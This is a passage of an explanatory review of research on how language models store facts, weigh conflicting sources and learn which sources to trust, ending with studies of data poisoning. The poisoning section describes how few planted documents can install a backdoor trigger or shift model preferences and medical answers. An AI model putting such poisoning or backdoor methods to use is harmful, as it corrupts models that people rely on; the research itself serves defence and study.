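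GPT-2 models with between 1 million and 500 million parameters stored up to about 2 bits per parameter when training presented each fact 1,000 times, regardless of the models' depth or width. With 100 presentations, they stored up to about 1 bit per parameter. The biographies of 100,000 people, including their names, contain about 5.8 million bits, so a network with about 3 million parameters could hold them all after enough training. The researchers estimate that a model with 7 billion parameters could hold more than all the knowledge in the English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks.

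Storing a fact depends on how often training presents it, in whatever words. A thousand different biographies of one person took up slightly less capacity than one biography repeated a thousand times, probably because a model that always sees the same text also uses capacity to memorize its sentences.

### Seven eighths junk

These figures are for models trained only on useful biographies. Allen-Zhu and Li also trained models on text that was seven eighths junk. They kept the number of times each useful fact appeared the same, so training took eight times as long. In most runs, the junk was biographies of 100 million other people, each of whom appeared too rarely for the model to learn anything about them. In another run, the junk repeatedly described the same 1,000 people.

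| Junk in the training text | Appearances of each useful fact | Useful facts stored, compared with 100 appearances and no junk |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million people | 100 | 1/20 |
| 100 million people | 300 | 1/3 |
| 100 million people | 600 | 2/3 |
| 100 million people | 1,000 | about 3/4 |
| 1,000 people | 100 | the same |
| 100 million people, useful text marked | 100 | 1/2 |
| 100 million people, useful text marked | 300 | the same |

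Junk text about 100 million people cut the model's capacity for useful facts by a factor of 20, although it contradicted none of those facts. Repeating the useful facts more often made up for much of the loss. But even when each fact appeared 1,000 times, the model stored less than it would have with 100 appearances in clean text, and training took 80 times as long.

Junk biographies of the same 1,000 people did no harm, probably because the model soon learns them. They contain fewer than 100,000 bits, and once the model predicts them well, their loss is low and they hardly change the parameters. Junk biographies of 100 million people contain billions of bits, far more than the model can store. Their loss stays high, so every batch keeps pushing the parameters towards facts that will hardly ever come up again. These biographies also look exactly like the useful ones, so the model has no simple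 way to treat them differently.

Adding a special token at the start of every useful biography helped the model distinguish these biographies from junk text. The loss of capacity fell from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2, and it disappeared when each useful biography appeared 300 times. The model could learn what the token marked without being given a label, because the facts after it recurred. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that a domain name such as "wikipedia.org" at the start of a web page could serve the same purpose. However, their token marked facts that recur, and a model would need different evidence to learn which sources are accurate.

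### Facts below a critical proportion

Web text, unlike junk biographies, always contains more to learn. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies into educational web pages and trained models from the open Pythia family on the mixture. They used r for the proportion of biographical text in the mixture.

A model with 70 million parameters learned almost nothing about 320,000 people when their biographies made up between 10% and 25% of the training text. Its accuracy began to rise steadily only above 30%. A model with 410 million parameters, trained on biographies of 1.28 million people, had near-zero accuracy when the biographies made up 30% of the text or less, and 80% accuracy when they made up 40%. Models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters showed similar jumps.

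Training for longer, so that each biography appeared more often, did not solve the problem. At a proportion of 20%, Gu and colleagues trained the smaller model 16 times as long, until each biography had appeared about 3,000 times, but its accuracy was still close to zero. Allen-Zhu and Li's models, which were trained only on biographies, needed just 1,000 appearances to reach their full capacity.

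The researchers also measured how the necessary training time grew as the proportion r fell. Above 40%, it grew in line with 1/r, so halving r doubled the time and the model still needed to see each fact about the same number of times. Below 40%, the time grew much faster. At 25%, it was more than twice what an exponential curve fitted to the higher proportions predicted.

Gu and colleagues explain the threshold by competition for capacity. Suppose a model has room for one more bit, and a fact comes up once in every million tokens. Storing one bit of that fact lowers the average loss by one millionth of a bit per token. If using the same room to predict ordinary web text slightly better would lower the loss by two millionths, that is the better use. Whether the fact is worth storing therefore depends on how frequent it is compared with everything else. Longer training repeats the fact more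 times without changing its frequency.

The value of extra room for web text falls as models get larger, because they have already learned the most useful patterns. If the loss on web text follows the usual power law,

loss = C + A/M^α,

where M is the model's capacity and A, C and α (alpha) are constants, then one more unit of capacity lowers it by αA/M^(α+1). A fact becomes worth storing when its frequency exceeds roughly this value, so

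threshold frequency ∝ 1/M^(α+1).

All the invented people appear equally often, so they cross the threshold together, which explains the sudden jump in accuracy.

To test the formula, Gu and colleagues gave 100 groups of invented people different frequencies and looked for the frequency at which a model's accuracy dropped below 80%. They estimated α at 0.283 from the loss on web text, which predicts an exponent of 1.283, but the measured exponent was 1.152. The measured exponent means that a model ten times as large can learn facts about 14 times as rare. In three families of released models, larger models also reliably answered questions about rarer facts, though the researchers had to estimate each fact's frequency from views of its Wikipedia page.

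The theory assumes that training makes the best possible use of a model's capacity, but real training only approximates this. It also assumes that all facts are equally frequent. In real text, some facts appear more often than others and would cross the threshold much earlier, so a model's overall score on a subject would improve gradually even if each fact has a sharp threshold.

The competition affects skills as well as facts. When Gu and colleagues mixed in exercises on calculating the slope between two points, the models' accuracy jumped in the same way once the exercises reached a critical proportion of the text. A model may therefore fail to learn the correct rule even from flawless examples if they make up too little of the text.

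One remedy is to remove some of the facts while keeping the total amount of biographical text the same, so that the remaining facts appear more often. In one experiment, a model with 410 million parameters scored close to zero when trained on the full set of 1.28 million people. Training on a random quarter of them raised accuracy to 24%, and training on half raised it to 37%. With 62.5% of them, each fact appeared too rarely for the model to learn it, and accuracy fell back to nearly zero.

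Shorter text has the same effect, because more statements fit into the same space. Gu and colleagues reduced real Wikipedia biographies to a name, a birth date and an occupation, and added these summaries to the full texts. When the summaries came to 30% of the length of the original biographies, the model learned 20 times as many facts. The summaries made facts frequent enough for the model to store them at all, whereas the varied wording that Allen-Zhu and Li studied made stored facts easier to retrieve.

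### Two values for one person

So far, each fact had only one value. *Where Knowledge Collides* gave 1,000 invented people two biographies each, which named different universities or different employers, and gave another 1,000 people only one. It then continued training four language models, with 1 to 4 billion parameters, on this text and had each model complete a sentence about every person with two biographies.

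The four models gave the value from the second biography for between 486 and 503 of the 1,000 people. Frequency matching would produce an even split like this, since both values were equally common and nothing in the text marked one biography as more reliable. The models always gave their most probable answer, so a small difference in probability between the two values could decide the answer for any one person.

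Both values remained in the network. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, the prediction at first became more certain from layer to layer, as it did in a model trained on only one biography per person. The two models diverged at layer 40, after which the prediction became less certain in the one trained on conflicting biographies. The researchers then amplified the signals of the about 30 attention heads (the parts of a layer that move information between words) that most strongly supported the value the model had not given. This switched the answer to the other value in 84% to 99% of cases, depending on the model.

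With facts about the real world, the same intervention succeeded in only 48% to 78% of cases. The models' earlier training had already included the real names and places in many other contexts, which may have made the two values harder to separate. Neither value was true for an invented person, so this part of the experiment shows how a model handles two evenly matched values, but can't show whether it tends to favour the truth.

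### When a false fact replaces a true one

A model can also learn conflicting values one after the other, when someone trains a false fact into one that already stores the true fact. Model editing does this by changing selected weights so that the model gives a new answer. *The Truth Beneath the Tokens* (Baser, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) examined edits that replaced true facts with false ones, and still recovered the original answer for about 80% of held-out facts, averaged over three models and five editing methods. The edits had changed the models' usual answers in 85% to 97% of cases, so most of the original facts remained recoverable even after the answers changed.

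Some facts lost during ordinary fine-tuning can also be recovered. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) describes a model with 1 billion parameters that lost some of its old facts while it learned new ones. When the researchers removed the single strongest direction of change from each weight update, part of the lost knowledge came back. At the point where each model got 34% of the new facts right, the altered model recalled 88% of the old facts about real entities, and the unaltered model recalled 73%.

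Invented facts survived in a similar way in the experiment by O'Neill and colleagues. In 54 cases, a model trained on repeated sentences failed every question about an earlier fact. Learning the fact had raised the log-probability of the sentence stating it, and a median of 69% of this increase remained at the end. Giving one answer therefore does not prove that a model has lost another it learned earlier, whether that other answer is true or false.

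Models also retain information about when they learned something. *Fresh in memory* (2025) reports that after Llama-3.2-1B was trained on several sets of entities, one after another, its activations for them lined up in the order of training. With further fine-tuning, the model could use this information. In principle, the information could help distinguish an old value from its replacement. But the sets described different entities, not conflicting versions of the same facts, and the latest value is not always correct.

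### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and colleagues derived a minimum error rate for facts that follow no pattern. This minimum depends on the singleton rate, the share of training examples about questions that appear only once. It holds even for a corpus without junk, conflicts or mistakes, because such a corpus still leaves some facts out.

Imagine a corpus with ten statements about birthdays: four about Albert Einstein, three about Marie Curie, and one each about three little-known people. The singleton rate, the share of statements about people who appear only once, is 3/10. The chance that the next such statement is about someone new is also about 30%, by an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing. Even a model that memorized all ten statements would have to guess the birthdays of new people when imitating this kind of text, and a guess is right only once in 365 times.

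For a large corpus, the theorem states that with a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

Here s is the singleton rate, N is the number of training examples, and E is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays. The last term, δ (delta), measures how far the model's probabilities are from the proportions in the corpus, and should be small after pretraining.

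With 10 million statements about birthdays and a singleton rate of 20%, the second term is about 0.5 percentage points and the third about 4.2, so a model with δ = 0 gets at least 15.3% of birthdays wrong. With a billion statements, the correction terms shrink and the minimum rises to 18.9%. Kalai and colleagues describe an algorithm whose error rate in this second case would be at most 20%, so the bound is close to the lowest error rate that a model with δ = 0 can achieve.

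The theorem assumes that each answer can be written in only one way, and it allows "I don't know" as an answer. A model that gave this answer for every unfamiliar name would make no errors, but its output would no longer match the proportions in the corpus, and δ would be large. The bound therefore applies to models that have only been pretrained, and later training can reduce errors by making "I don't know" a more frequent answer.

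Real networks should do worse than the bound, because they fail to store many of the facts they have read. Allen-Zhu and Li's models needed to see each fact hundreds of times to fill their capacity, and in Gu and colleagues' mixtures even thousands of times were sometimes too few. Mistakes in the corpus would add errors. If the only statement of someone's birthday is wrong, the model has no correct date to learn, and a larger or better-trained model would only reproduce the mistake more reliably.

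## Whether models learn which sources to trust

A model could do better than choosing the most common answer if it learned which sources tend to be right. REALM learned this from a record of who gave each answer, but a model trained on web pages would have to judge a source by the page's style, its address or the other claims on it.

A model can lower its training loss by using cues to a source's reliability, such as whether a page cites references. Suppose careful authors write 30% of the pages on a subject and give the correct answer 90% of the time. Everyone else gives it 20% of the time and otherwise repeats one popular myth. The correct answer then appears on 41% of pages, so the most likely answer from a model that ignores the source will be the myth. Suppose also that 80% of the careful authors' pages cite references, compared with 10% of the others. The correct answer then appears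 on 74% of the pages with references and 26% of those without. A model that learns these two frequencies separately has a lower loss than one that learns only the overall frequency, and its most likely answer will be correct when it continues a text with references.

Trusting a source can mean two things for a model. While reading a prompt, a model trusts some sources more than others if the source of a passage affects its answer. During training, it does so if a document's source affects how much training on that document changes its later answers. A model might reject a conspiracy site's claim in its prompt and still learn the claim from training on the same page.

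### Truthful sources as a group

*Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) proposes that models can tell truth from falsehood because truthful sources resemble each other. A newspaper and a health agency, for example, may both write formally and agree on many facts, though no source is right about everything. The researchers use the word "persona" for the features that such a group has in common. A model that recognizes the persona can continue a text as a truthful author would, even on a subject it has never seen that author write about.

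The researchers tested this on small transformers trained from scratch on equations. Each equation started with a letter naming its source, followed by two numbers, an invented operator and a result. Every operator had two meanings, such as addition and subtraction, and the researchers picked one at random as the true one. In one dataset, sources A and B used the true meaning of every operator at least 80% of the time, and C and D used it at most 20% of the time. In the other dataset, each of the four sources was truthful about a different set of operators, so there was no truthful group.

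Joshi and colleagues then trained a probe to predict, just before the model answered, whether it would give the true answer. They trained the probe on half of the operators and tested it on the other half. The probe did better when the model's training data contained a truthful group. Without one, its performance varied widely between runs.

Another experiment used seven sources and four operators, but four of the sources never used the fourth operator in the training data. When the other three included a truthful source, the model predicted that a source that had been truthful about the other operators would also be truthful about the fourth. Otherwise, it predicted a false answer for the most truthful source, because the source with the most similar record was wrong about that operator.

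The model appears to calculate both answers and then select one according to the source. Regardless of which source was named in the equation, probes recovered the true answer from the model's activations in 92% to 100% of cases and the false one in 79% to 96%. They recovered the result of an unrelated operation in at most 48% of cases.

Since the researchers chose the true meanings at random, nothing in the four-source equations favours A and B over C and D. The model could learn how the sources divided into two camps, but not which camp was right. A model trained on real text would need further evidence to learn that, such as facts it can check against each other, or guidance from its developers.

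### Switching a model to truthful answers

If a model has already learned to separate truthful sources from untruthful ones, a little fine-tuning might make it answer like a truthful source on every subject. Joshi and colleagues tried this with Alpaca, an early chatbot, and TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer with common misconceptions. They fine-tuned the model on true answers to 80% of the questions and tested it on the rest, which concerned unrelated facts.

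| Fine-tuning data | Truthful answers on TruthfulQA | Truthful answers on another set of misconceptions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 54% |
| True answers to TruthfulQA questions | 74% | 59% |
| False answers to TruthfulQA questions | 10% | 31% |
| TriviaQA (ordinary trivia) | 24% | 45% |
| MS MARCO (search questions) | 38% | 49% |

A language model graded the TruthfulQA answers in the table. Human judges were stricter but also saw a large rise, from 32% to 58%. Using a quarter of the fine-tuning examples had about the same effect as using all of them, which suggests the model changed how it chose answers instead of learning new facts. Training on ordinary trivia did not help, so practice at answering questions can't explain the gain.

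The form of the questions might explain the gain on TruthfulQA. Joshi and colleagues point out that many of its questions assume something false, and that "no" is often the correct answer. A model could therefore score better by learning to contradict the question. On the other set of misconceptions, which had only 83 questions, the gain from true answers was 5 points, well within the margin of error. The researchers also found that, before Alpaca answered, a probe could predict better than chance whether the answer would be truthful. The probe had only the question to work from, so it was probably detecting the question's style or a false assumption in it.

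### A truth signal without stylistic cues

A model could also judge a source by its other claims. Someone who writes that the moon landing was a hoax is more likely than most people to also write that the Earth is flat. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) showed that this tendency of false claims to appear together is enough for a model to develop an internal distinction between true and false statements.

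Their training examples contain two claims, each made up of a subject and an attribute, such as "capital of France" and "Paris". With probability ρ (rho), both claims are correct. Otherwise, both attributes are random. A model that has memorized the correct attributes can therefore check the first claim to find out whether to expect a correct second one. If there are very many possible attributes, this lowers its average loss on the second attribute by

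H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ) bits.

The gain peaks at one bit when ρ = 0.5 and is only 0.08 bits when ρ = 0.99. Even so, a one-layer transformer trained at ρ = 0.99 learned to distinguish true claims from false ones. It memorized the correct attributes within 1,000 training steps and at first predicted them after both true and false claims. After about 7,500 steps, a simple classifier could suddenly separate true from false examples using the model's activations. At about the same time, the model became less confident in the correct second attribute when the first had been false.

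The network makes this distinction by comparing the attribute it recalls with the one it reads. If the two match, parts of their representations cancel, which leaves a shorter vector. The next step rescales every vector to a standard length, which strengthens the remaining signal, including the prediction for the second claim. If they don't match, nothing cancels and the prediction stays weak.

Llama-3-8B, a model trained on ordinary text, behaves as the theory predicts. After two false sentences, the probability it assigned to the correct answer to a new question was about 4.6 times lower than after two true ones. When Ravfogel and colleagues shifted the model's activations in the direction that separates true from false statements, that probability rose again.

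The evidence that false claims cluster in real text is weaker. In a collection of 2,913 news articles, annotators had marked about 2% of event mentions as certainly false, and two mentions from the same article were both false about twice as often as expected by chance. But these labels mark whether an article presents an event as having happened, so an accurate report that a meeting did not take place would count as "false". The figures are therefore weak evidence of how often false claims appear together.

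In the experiment, "true" also means the attribute that occurs most often with a subject, and the errors are random. If a group of sources all made the same false claims, as with the single false rule in Krestnikov's experiments, a model could check those claims against each other as easily as true ones.

### Learning more from a reliable source

These experiments test how a model uses the text in its prompt. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) studied whether a source's past reliability also affects what a model learns in later training. They fine-tuned a language model with 2.8 billion parameters in two stages.

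Researchers gave famous people meaningless aliases such as "xyz". In the first stage, they trained a model on definitions, which state whom an alias stands for, and on separate questions and answers about the aliases. Every definition began with a tag, which was one of two random strings. Definitions with the reliable tag agreed with the answers, so if one identified xyz as Cleopatra, the answers described xyz as a queen. Definitions with the unreliable tag always named someone other than the person the answers described.

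The second stage contained only definitions of new aliases, some with the reliable tag and some with the unreliable one. All the definitions were correct, so nothing in this stage rewarded the model for treating the tags differently. Yet the model later answered questions about the new aliases better when their definitions had carried the reliable tag. The difference was small but consistent over 20 repetitions. The researchers call this implicit meta-learning, because ordinary training had changed how the model learned from later text.

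In the Pythia family of models, the effect first became noticeable at 1 billion parameters and grew with model size. Krasheninnikov and colleagues expected this, since a model can detect that a definition conflicts with the answers only if it has already learned something about the person. But even a tiny model trained from scratch on a simpler task, with numbers instead of people, showed a weak version of the effect, as did an image network.

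When the tags were 95% rather than 100% reliable, the model relied on them more than on the evidence about a particular alias. It absorbed wrong definitions with the reliable tag more than correct ones with the unreliable tag. A model could therefore readily learn the occasional mistakes of a source that is usually right.

In one result that does not fit the others, the model did better with a tag it had never seen than with the reliable one. The researchers had used the new tag to define some aliases in the second stage, then asked the model directly for the name behind an alias. The first stage may have mainly taught the model to discount the unreliable tag, but that wouldn't explain why it did worse with the reliable tag than with an unknown one. Krasheninnikov and colleagues have no explanation for this. When they combined the two stages into one, the model did better with the reliable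 tag than with the new one.

The mechanism is also uncertain. Before the second stage, the researchers compared how a new definition would change the model's parameters with how matching questions and answers would change them. The changes were more similar for definitions with the reliable tag, so learning such a definition should also help more with the questions. Small training batches are thought to encourage this similarity. The effect did shrink as batches grew, but the model's overall performance also fell.

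### Formal style and agreement with the majority

Real documents don't carry reliability tags, but a model may use their style in the same way. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on two conflicting biographies of each of 1,000 invented people. The two biographies differed in style, and each appeared in five wordings. They then tested which biography's facts the model assigned higher probability when stated in short, neutral sentences.

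| Styles compared | Facts on which the model preferred the version in the first style |
|---|---|
| Newspaper and novel | 63.9% |
| Scientific report and novel | 61.8% |
| Newspaper and social media | 60.7% |
| Correct and poor spelling | 59.5% |
| Newspaper and scientific report | 50.3% |
| Social media and novel | 50.2% |

A model that ignored style would score 50%, so the preference is real but modest. It also varies by type of fact, with the model preferring the newspaper version to the novel version for 80% of birth dates but only 55% of employers. Writing the test sentences in the style of a novel made no difference, so the model is not simply recalling whichever version resembles the test. In the Pythia family, the preference for newspapers over social media grew with model size.

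Li and colleagues suggest that models favour styles whose content usually agrees with the rest of their training data. To test this, they attributed conflicting biographies to two groups of invented newspapers. For some people, they added neutral biographies that supported one group's version nine times as often as the other's. The model then preferred that group's version even for people who had no supporting biographies. When both groups had equal support, it had no preference. The researchers also reversed the model's preference for newspaper style over novel style by making the novels' version agree with most of the other text.

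This shows that agreement with other text can create a preference, but not that it created the original preference. Models also learned formal biographies faster when nothing contradicted them, so newspaper style may be easier to learn from. If models judge reliability by agreement, a site that repeats a widespread myth will seem reliable to them. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn of the same danger with popular conspiracy theories.

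Even a clear warning may not prevent a model from learning a false claim. *Believe It or Not* (2025) describes models trained on false documents that carried disclaimers. The models easily recognized that the documents were false when asked, but training on them still made the models more likely to treat the claims as true. The disclaimers only weakened this effect, while instructing the model to pretend that the information was true largely prevented it, perhaps because the training then changed how the model plays a role rather than how it ordinarily answers.

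### Source addresses in pretraining

Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment with a special token suggested that web addresses could help a model store useful facts. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) tried this on real web text. For the first 90% of training, they put the site's address, such as "en.wikipedia.org", before each document. They left the addresses out for the last 10% so that the model would also work without them.

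A model with 1.6 billion parameters scored 56.7% on average over ten benchmarks after training on 160 billion tokens, compared with 55.7% for standard training. Standard training needed 240 billion tokens to reach the same score. Gao and colleagues trained each model only once, but they found gains with three web datasets and four model sizes.

The addresses also affected the trained model's answers. On a test of common sense, it scored 54.7% without an address. Putting the address of Fact Monster, a trivia site, before the question raised the score to 60.9%, and the address of 4chan, an anonymous message board, lowered it to 53.6%. The model had evidently learned to continue text differently depending on which site it came from.

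It is less clear whether the model learned more from better sites during training. When Gao and colleagues replaced every address with a random string, the average score was still 56.7%, so the benefit did not depend on what the names mean. The model might have learned which strings marked useful documents, as Krasheninnikov's model did with its tags. Or it might have learned only which documents belong together, without estimating their quality. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) gives some support to the second explanation. Adding addresses sped up training there too, but adding scores for each document's educational quality made no noticeable difference. If models gained mainly by giving good documents more weight, the scores should have helped.

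Labels can also stop a model from learning to recognize sources by itself. In *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) generated sequences from 32 artificial grammars, which stood in for sources. Five labels together identified each grammar. The researchers added some or all of these labels to half of the training sequences, then tested the models without labels. The table shows how often the models completed a sequence grammatically.

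| Length of the prompt | No labels in training | Three labels | All five labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 tokens | 81% | 7% | 0% |
| 10 tokens | 83% | 88% | 74% |
| 25 tokens | 82% | 88% | 83% |
| 50 tokens | 83% | 86% | 82% |

With short prompts, the models trained with three or five labels could not identify the grammar, and a probe found almost no information about it in their activations. With longer prompts they caught up, and those trained with three labels did slightly better. Many questions to a chatbot are short and contain few clues about what kind of source would answer them well, so this weakness could matter in practice.

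### Conflicting sources in the prompt

Chatbots that search the web have to choose between sources as they read. In *The SMeL Test*, Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) examined whether models do this, using invented government agencies, crimes and disasters that no model could know about. A language model wrote documents about each one in the style of sources ranging from the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* to fan fiction, each with a matching web address. Ahdritz and Kleiman instructed the tested models to ignore untrustworthy sources. The table gives error rates for tasks involving fan fiction.

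| Task | Error | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer a question when only fan fiction covers it | Answering instead of saying "I don't know" | 99.8% | 71.3% | 99.8% |
| Answer a question when fan fiction contradicts *Britannica* | Not giving *Britannica*'s answer | 24.3% | 6.7% | 2.8% |
| Summarize both documents | Including the fact from the fan fiction | 29.5% | 6.7% | 48.7% |

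Models that reason step by step before answering, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, did well when a better source contradicted the fan fiction. When nothing contradicted it, o3 almost always repeated the unreliable claim. Larger models were not consistently better than smaller ones from the same family. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

Every model could identify the more trustworthy sources when asked, so the failures came from not applying that judgement. On pairs of real news articles with an invented detail inserted, Gemini 2.5 Pro made errors in 24% of cases, mostly by answering "I don't know". When asked to explain one such answer, it identified the Reuters article as the more trustworthy of the two but did not use that article's answer. In some summaries, it flagged a fan fiction document as unreliable early in its reasoning but later included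 the document's claims.

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, presented conflicting facts as plain tables to remove differences in style. They measured how far a model's probabilities moved when they attributed each table to an invented source. Across 13 open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, government agencies ranked highest, followed by newspapers, then private individuals and social media users. The models also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers.

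Repetition could overturn this ranking. The researchers set a claim from a government source against one from social media, which they presented in three ways.

| Presentation of the social media claim | Average shift towards it (percentage points) | Source the models then preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Two tables from two different users | 33.9 | Social media |
| The same table twice, from one user | 30.0 | Social media |
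| One table attributed to two users | 6.2 | Government |

The number of times a claim was repeated influenced these models far more than the number of people who made it, even though a second independent witness should count for much more than the same person repeating a claim. The effect resembles frequency matching, but it occurs within a single prompt, without any training.

Models' answers about which sources are credible are also an imperfect guide to how they use those sources. Schuster and colleagues prompted models to pick the more credible of two sources, then compared the answers with the models' choices between conflicting facts. In 139 of 195 comparisons, the answers favored the same source as the choices did, and the preference was significantly stronger in the answers. In 38, the answers favored the other source.

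Asking a model to consider the credibility of sources before it answers helps only somewhat. In a small experiment in *ConflictScore* (2026), a model rated the trustworthiness of its retrieved documents before revising its answers, and its score on TruthfulQA rose from 85.03 to 85.19. Schuster and colleagues found that telling models to ignore repetition weakened the effect of repetition, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. They had better results from fine-tuning a model with 4 billion parameters to give the same probabilities whether or not a table appeared twice. This fine-tuning, combined with a prompt about credibility, reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79%, and it also worked for kinds of source that were not in the fine-tuning data.

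Training can also make a model more gullible. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reports on models trained to accept facts that appear inside a special tag in the prompt. When a user disputed a false fact from the prompt, the original model stood by the fact in 0.6% of conversations and the trained models in 47% to 55%. The original model's activations clearly marked such facts as false. In the trained models, this signal had almost disappeared for facts inside the tag and was much weaker even for the same facts outside it. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends testing models on misleading updates as well as correct ones, because a model that accepts every correction would otherwise seem good at judging sources.

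## A small number of false documents in a large corpus

Training sets for language models contain billions or trillions of tokens, so a few hundred false documents make up a tiny proportion of the text. Adding more training data reduces their effect only if that effect depends on their proportion rather than their absolute number. Researchers study this by deliberately planting false or harmful documents in training data, which is called data poisoning. Their results depend on whether the corpus contains other documents about the same question as the planted ones.

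### 250 documents and a hidden cue

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch on 6 to 260 billion tokens. They planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in the training data, each containing a particular phrase followed by gibberish. They wanted to create a backdoor, a hidden response to a cue, so that the model would produce gibberish when a prompt contained the phrase and write normally otherwise.

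The backdoor did not work with 100 documents, but with 250 it worked about equally well in models of every size tested. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

The number of planted examples also mattered more than their proportion when the researchers taught a partly trained model to switch from English to German in response to a cue. In fine-tuning, the number needed for a backdoor hardly changed when they increased the harmless data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

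Frequency matching explains why adding ordinary text made so little difference. In these corpora, gibberish followed the cue every time, and another 200 billion tokens of ordinary text do not change that because they never contain the cue. This is consistent with image networks' tolerance of random labels, which depends on the correct label remaining the most common. The 250 documents all taught the same response to the cue, and the corpora contained no correct examples to outnumber them.

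The result is harder to reconcile with the experiments of Gu and colleagues, in which models failed to learn facts that appeared below a critical frequency in the training data, however many times they saw them. A likely reason for the difference is that the backdoor is a single rule that helps predict a long stretch of text in every planted document. A birth date helps predict only a few tokens, so it has to appear more frequently to be worth storing.

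Souly and colleagues tested only simple behaviours. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor, but they did not test whether backdoors survive the later training that turns a pretrained model into a chatbot.

### When true documents compete

These experiments do not show that 250 documents can overturn a well-documented fact, because the effect on such a fact depends on the proportion of false statements among all statements on the same question. If a corpus names Canberra as Australia's capital 10,000 times and Sydney 250 times, Sydney has 2.4% of the mentions. In a corpus 20 times as large with the same 250 errors, it has 0.12%. For someone who appears on only three web pages, four new false pages would be a majority.

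In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) continued training Qwen models on text containing only true and false statements about 52 facts, such as which animal runs fastest, and varied the proportion of false statements. When 10% of the statements were false, the models gave the false answer 5% to 9% of the time. At 50%, they gave it 27% to 33% of the time, and at 90% or more, over 55% of the time. Many of the remaining answers were neither the true nor the false one.

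Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, found a sharper change with national capitals. They continued training two small Qwen models on text that included 465 true statements about each country's capital. With 500 false statements added per country (52% of the total), the models preferred the false capital in 54.5% of direct tests. With 1,000 (68%), they preferred it in all of them. The preference therefore changed roughly when false statements became the majority. Krestnikov's models showed a similar change with a consistent false rule.

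However, the Qwen models had presumably read the true capitals many times in pretraining. A majority in the latest stage of training was enough to override that, so the order of training matters as well as the total count.

On topics that ordinary text rarely covers, the absolute amount of planted text seems to matter more than its proportion. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) pretrained models on web text with a little added text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault. They measured how much more often the models preferred the favoured company. They trained larger models on proportionally more text, so the results include similar amounts of planted text at very different proportions. The token counts in the table are calculated from each model's size and proportion of planted text.

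| Model size (parameters) | Proportion of planted text | Planted tokens | Increase in preference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | 9.5 |
| 709 million | 0.001% | 280,000 | 11.1 |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | 18.6 |
| 709 million | 0.01% | 2.8 million | 17.6 |

Similar amounts of planted text had similar effects even though the proportions differed tenfold. This may be partly because larger models learn more from each example, which would offset the dilution. The effect also levelled off at around 20 points, so the last two rows are less informative than the first two.

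Instruction tuning, which teaches a model to answer requests, removed most of the effect in larger models. For a model with 1.3 billion parameters and 0.1% planted text, the increase fell from 19.0 points to 2.6.

### Medical misinformation and standard benchmarks

Medical misinformation in a training set appears alongside accurate text on the same subjects. Alber and colleagues (2025) replaced one million of the 100 billion tokens in a training set, or 0.001%, with misinformation about vaccines. According to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, this took 2,000 articles and increased harmful content in the model's answers by 4.8%. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* adds that the increase occurred on prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, and that scores on standard benchmarks did not change. TechSpot reports that the models also produced more harmful answers on medical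 topics that the planted articles did not cover.

Alber and colleagues estimated that a similar attack on a model trained on 2 trillion tokens would take 40,000 articles. Their estimate keeps the proportion fixed, so 20 times as many tokens need 20 times as many articles. The results of Souly and colleagues suggest that fewer articles might be enough if nothing contradicted them. Those results do not show whether fewer would be enough for vaccines, because a web corpus contains a great deal of accurate text about them.

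An experiment by Tian and Rizoiu shows how a benchmark can miss such damage. They trained a Qwen model with 9 billion parameters on documents that put the spleen on the wrong side of the body. The model then preferred the false version in all 12 direct tests of the spleen's position. They also tested it on MMLU, a benchmark of 14,042 questions in 57 subjects. Only six of the questions mention the spleen, and only two ask where it is. The model got both right, but getting both wrong would have changed its total score by less than 0.02 percentage points.

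### Why a truthful control matters

Nearly all the drop in the model's MMLU score came from further training on a narrow set of texts, not from their falsehoods. The score fell from 77.4% to 69.3% after training with the false documents, and to 69.6% when Tian and Rizoiu trained the same model on matching documents that put the spleen in the right place.

They used the same kind of control for capitals. For each model trained on false statements, they trained another from the same random seed on the same number of true statements, with the same sentence patterns in the same order. Only the city differed, with Berlin given as the capital of France in one model's training data and Paris in the other's. Any consistent difference between the two models should come from the false content.

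Without this control, some failures would look like effects of misinformation. In one test, a Llama model had to answer A or B to show which of two groups of cities contained a country's capital. It gave an invalid reply to 648 of 768 prompts after training on false capitals, and to all 768 after training on true ones. In the second case, it usually repeated a passage from its training text, although it could still name every capital correctly.

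### From a false answer to a wrong decision

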